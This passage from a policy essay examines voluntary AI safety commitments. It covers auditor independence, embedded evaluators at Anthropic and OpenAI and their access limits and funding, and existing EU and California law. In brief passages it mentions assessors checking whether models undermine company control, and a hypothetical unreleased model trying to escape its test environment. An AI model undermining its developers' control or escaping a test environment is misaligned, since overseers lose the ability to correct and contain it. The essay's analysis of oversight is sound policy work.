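Its largest gap may be in the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that hired the firm that designed its controls would therefore keep the promise as fully as one that hired a demanding auditor. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but her point is easy to confirm from the four layers. She advises buyers to ask which safeguards an assessor examined, which they left out, and whether they were free to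 report bad news.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo sells evaluation work, but the incident supports its case, because the model behind most of the activity was never meant for release and pre-release testing would not have covered it.

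An embedded evaluator works inside the company and has access to at least some of its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" the same month.

#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident, had begun receiving this kind of access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

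The first results came three weeks later and covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

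Readers of such a report have to trust METR's judgement because they can't follow its reasoning, but that is still better than having to trust Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Publishing this partial disagreement is much better evidence of METR's independence than a clause in a contract.

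Anthropic's reason for redacting is plausible for this subject, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same. It would be much less convincing for the figures in the checklist above, because a rival learns little from the share of harmful requests a model refuses or from how many planted errors reviewers catch.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes work by four organisations. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models undermine OpenAI's control over them. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's own tests missed. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

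Two of the assessors have described their terms in detail, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Limited to agreed subjects; free discussion only with pre-approved employees | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, and selected tests and records |
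| What the company can withhold from the public | Certain sensitive information, but not conclusions | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately | Non-public information, and every result on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can reveal about these limits | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions | Which access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether redactions mattered |

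Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees' conversations show an outsider what to look for, such as the warning signs that some OpenAI staff noticed weeks before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

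The ban on publishing results about internal models may be a more serious limit than the missing Slack access. Transluce could not tell the public if it found that an unreleased model was trying to escape its test environment. It could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's independent Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report. Whether that is enough depends on what the committee does, which outsiders would struggle to find out.

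Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors and of OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. However, he concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, and notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning that promise. The exact claim matters here because OpenAI has embedded assessors without letting outsiders see everything its employees see.

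#### Who pays

An evaluator who depends on a company's money has a reason to please it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). An investment of that size could produce the expertise evaluation needs, but it also gives Accenture a lot to lose if the relationship ends.

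An evaluator can have a financial conflict of interest even when nobody is paying for a favourable report. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which speaks well of it, but it is awkward for an evaluator to criticise a company that might one day make such an offer.

### The case for letting firms regulate themselves

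Speed is the most obvious advantage. METR published its first embedded assessment less than two months after Amodei promised embedded evaluators. At roughly the same time as the accord, the European Union was postponing its human-oversight duties for high-risk systems by at least 16 months.

Firms also know their systems better than anyone else. Trump made this argument when he told reporters that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. Regulators can't easily write a good rule about written reasoning or probes unless somebody who builds them explains how they work. But this knowledge gap is also a reason to give outsiders more access, which is the purpose of employee-like access.

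Flexibility is probably self-regulation's strongest point. Safeguards go out of date quickly, and a law can keep an old one in use. A law requiring Anthropic's earlier classifiers, for example, would have tied firms to a design that needs almost 30 times as much computing as the version the company was testing in December 2025. Wang and colleagues, who criticise how the 2023 commitments worked, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and follow one set of practices across several countries. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions open.

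### The case against

Breaking a voluntary promise carries no penalty, so a company can ignore it, keep part of it, or keep it in a way that nobody can verify. Wang and colleagues add that announcing the promise can do harm, because the public may believe a company has changed when it hasn't.

Competition makes this worse. Safeguards add computing costs, drive away customers and cause delay, and a rival that skips them avoids all three. Duball recounts a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI's executives pressed for faster testing months before the Hugging Face incident, and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that developers in such a race make unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences, so he wants legal liability and regulation. The companies' leaders partly agree about the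 pressure, since several have called for the whole industry to slow down.

Firms also choose what their promises cover and whether to make them at all. OpenAI decided what its assessors would study, which employees they could speak to freely and which models they could write about. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories. A promise by six American companies also has no effect on developers elsewhere who publish their models' weights.

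Firms have been good at inventing checks, and a legislature would probably not have come up with embedded evaluators or two-stage classifiers. But firms have been much less reliable at keeping a check once it becomes expensive, as Anthropic's retreat on data retention and OpenAI's narrower version of employee-like access suggest. It therefore makes sense to let firms experiment and then require the checks that work, at least for the largest developers. Timing is difficult because an early rule may require the wrong check, but waiting may mean that a disaster happens first.

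### What the law already requires

The European Union or California already requires some of what firms present as self-governance. The EU's requirements come mainly from the GDPR and the AI Act, whose strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to the most capable ones. California's come from its privacy law and from SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 and places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

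| Practice | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Training with feedback | No duty to use it, but developers must test the most capable models and reduce serious risks | No duty to use it, but large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks |
| Monitoring | Developers must track and report serious incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
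| Human review and approval | Required for high-risk uses, from December 2027 at the earliest | No general duty |
| Data minimisation | Required under the GDPR | Businesses under the privacy law may collect and keep only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate |
| Access control | Developers must protect the most capable models with adequate cybersecurity | Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights |
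| Outside audit | The AI Act does not require one for general-purpose models, but a voluntary code for complying with it expects outside evaluation in many cases | No duty, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |

Neither law specifies how to train a model or what failure rate is acceptable. SB 53 mostly enforces a developer's own commitments. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid false or misleading statements about it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The company writes the framework, so a modest one is easier to comply with than an ambitious one. The published framework is a better source for checking a claim than a blog post, because the company can be fined for not following it.

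The AI Act allows larger fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Courts can also impose costs. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident under a Californian law on computer access, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits come after the harm, but they can force a company to hand over records that no auditor would see in a voluntary audit.

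The United States has no comparable federal law. At the end of September 2026, Trump still opposed one and Congress was deadlocked. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a government testing programme before deployment, and would fine those that don't at least $1 million a day. Officials would decide what to test, a choice the accord leaves to the companies. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
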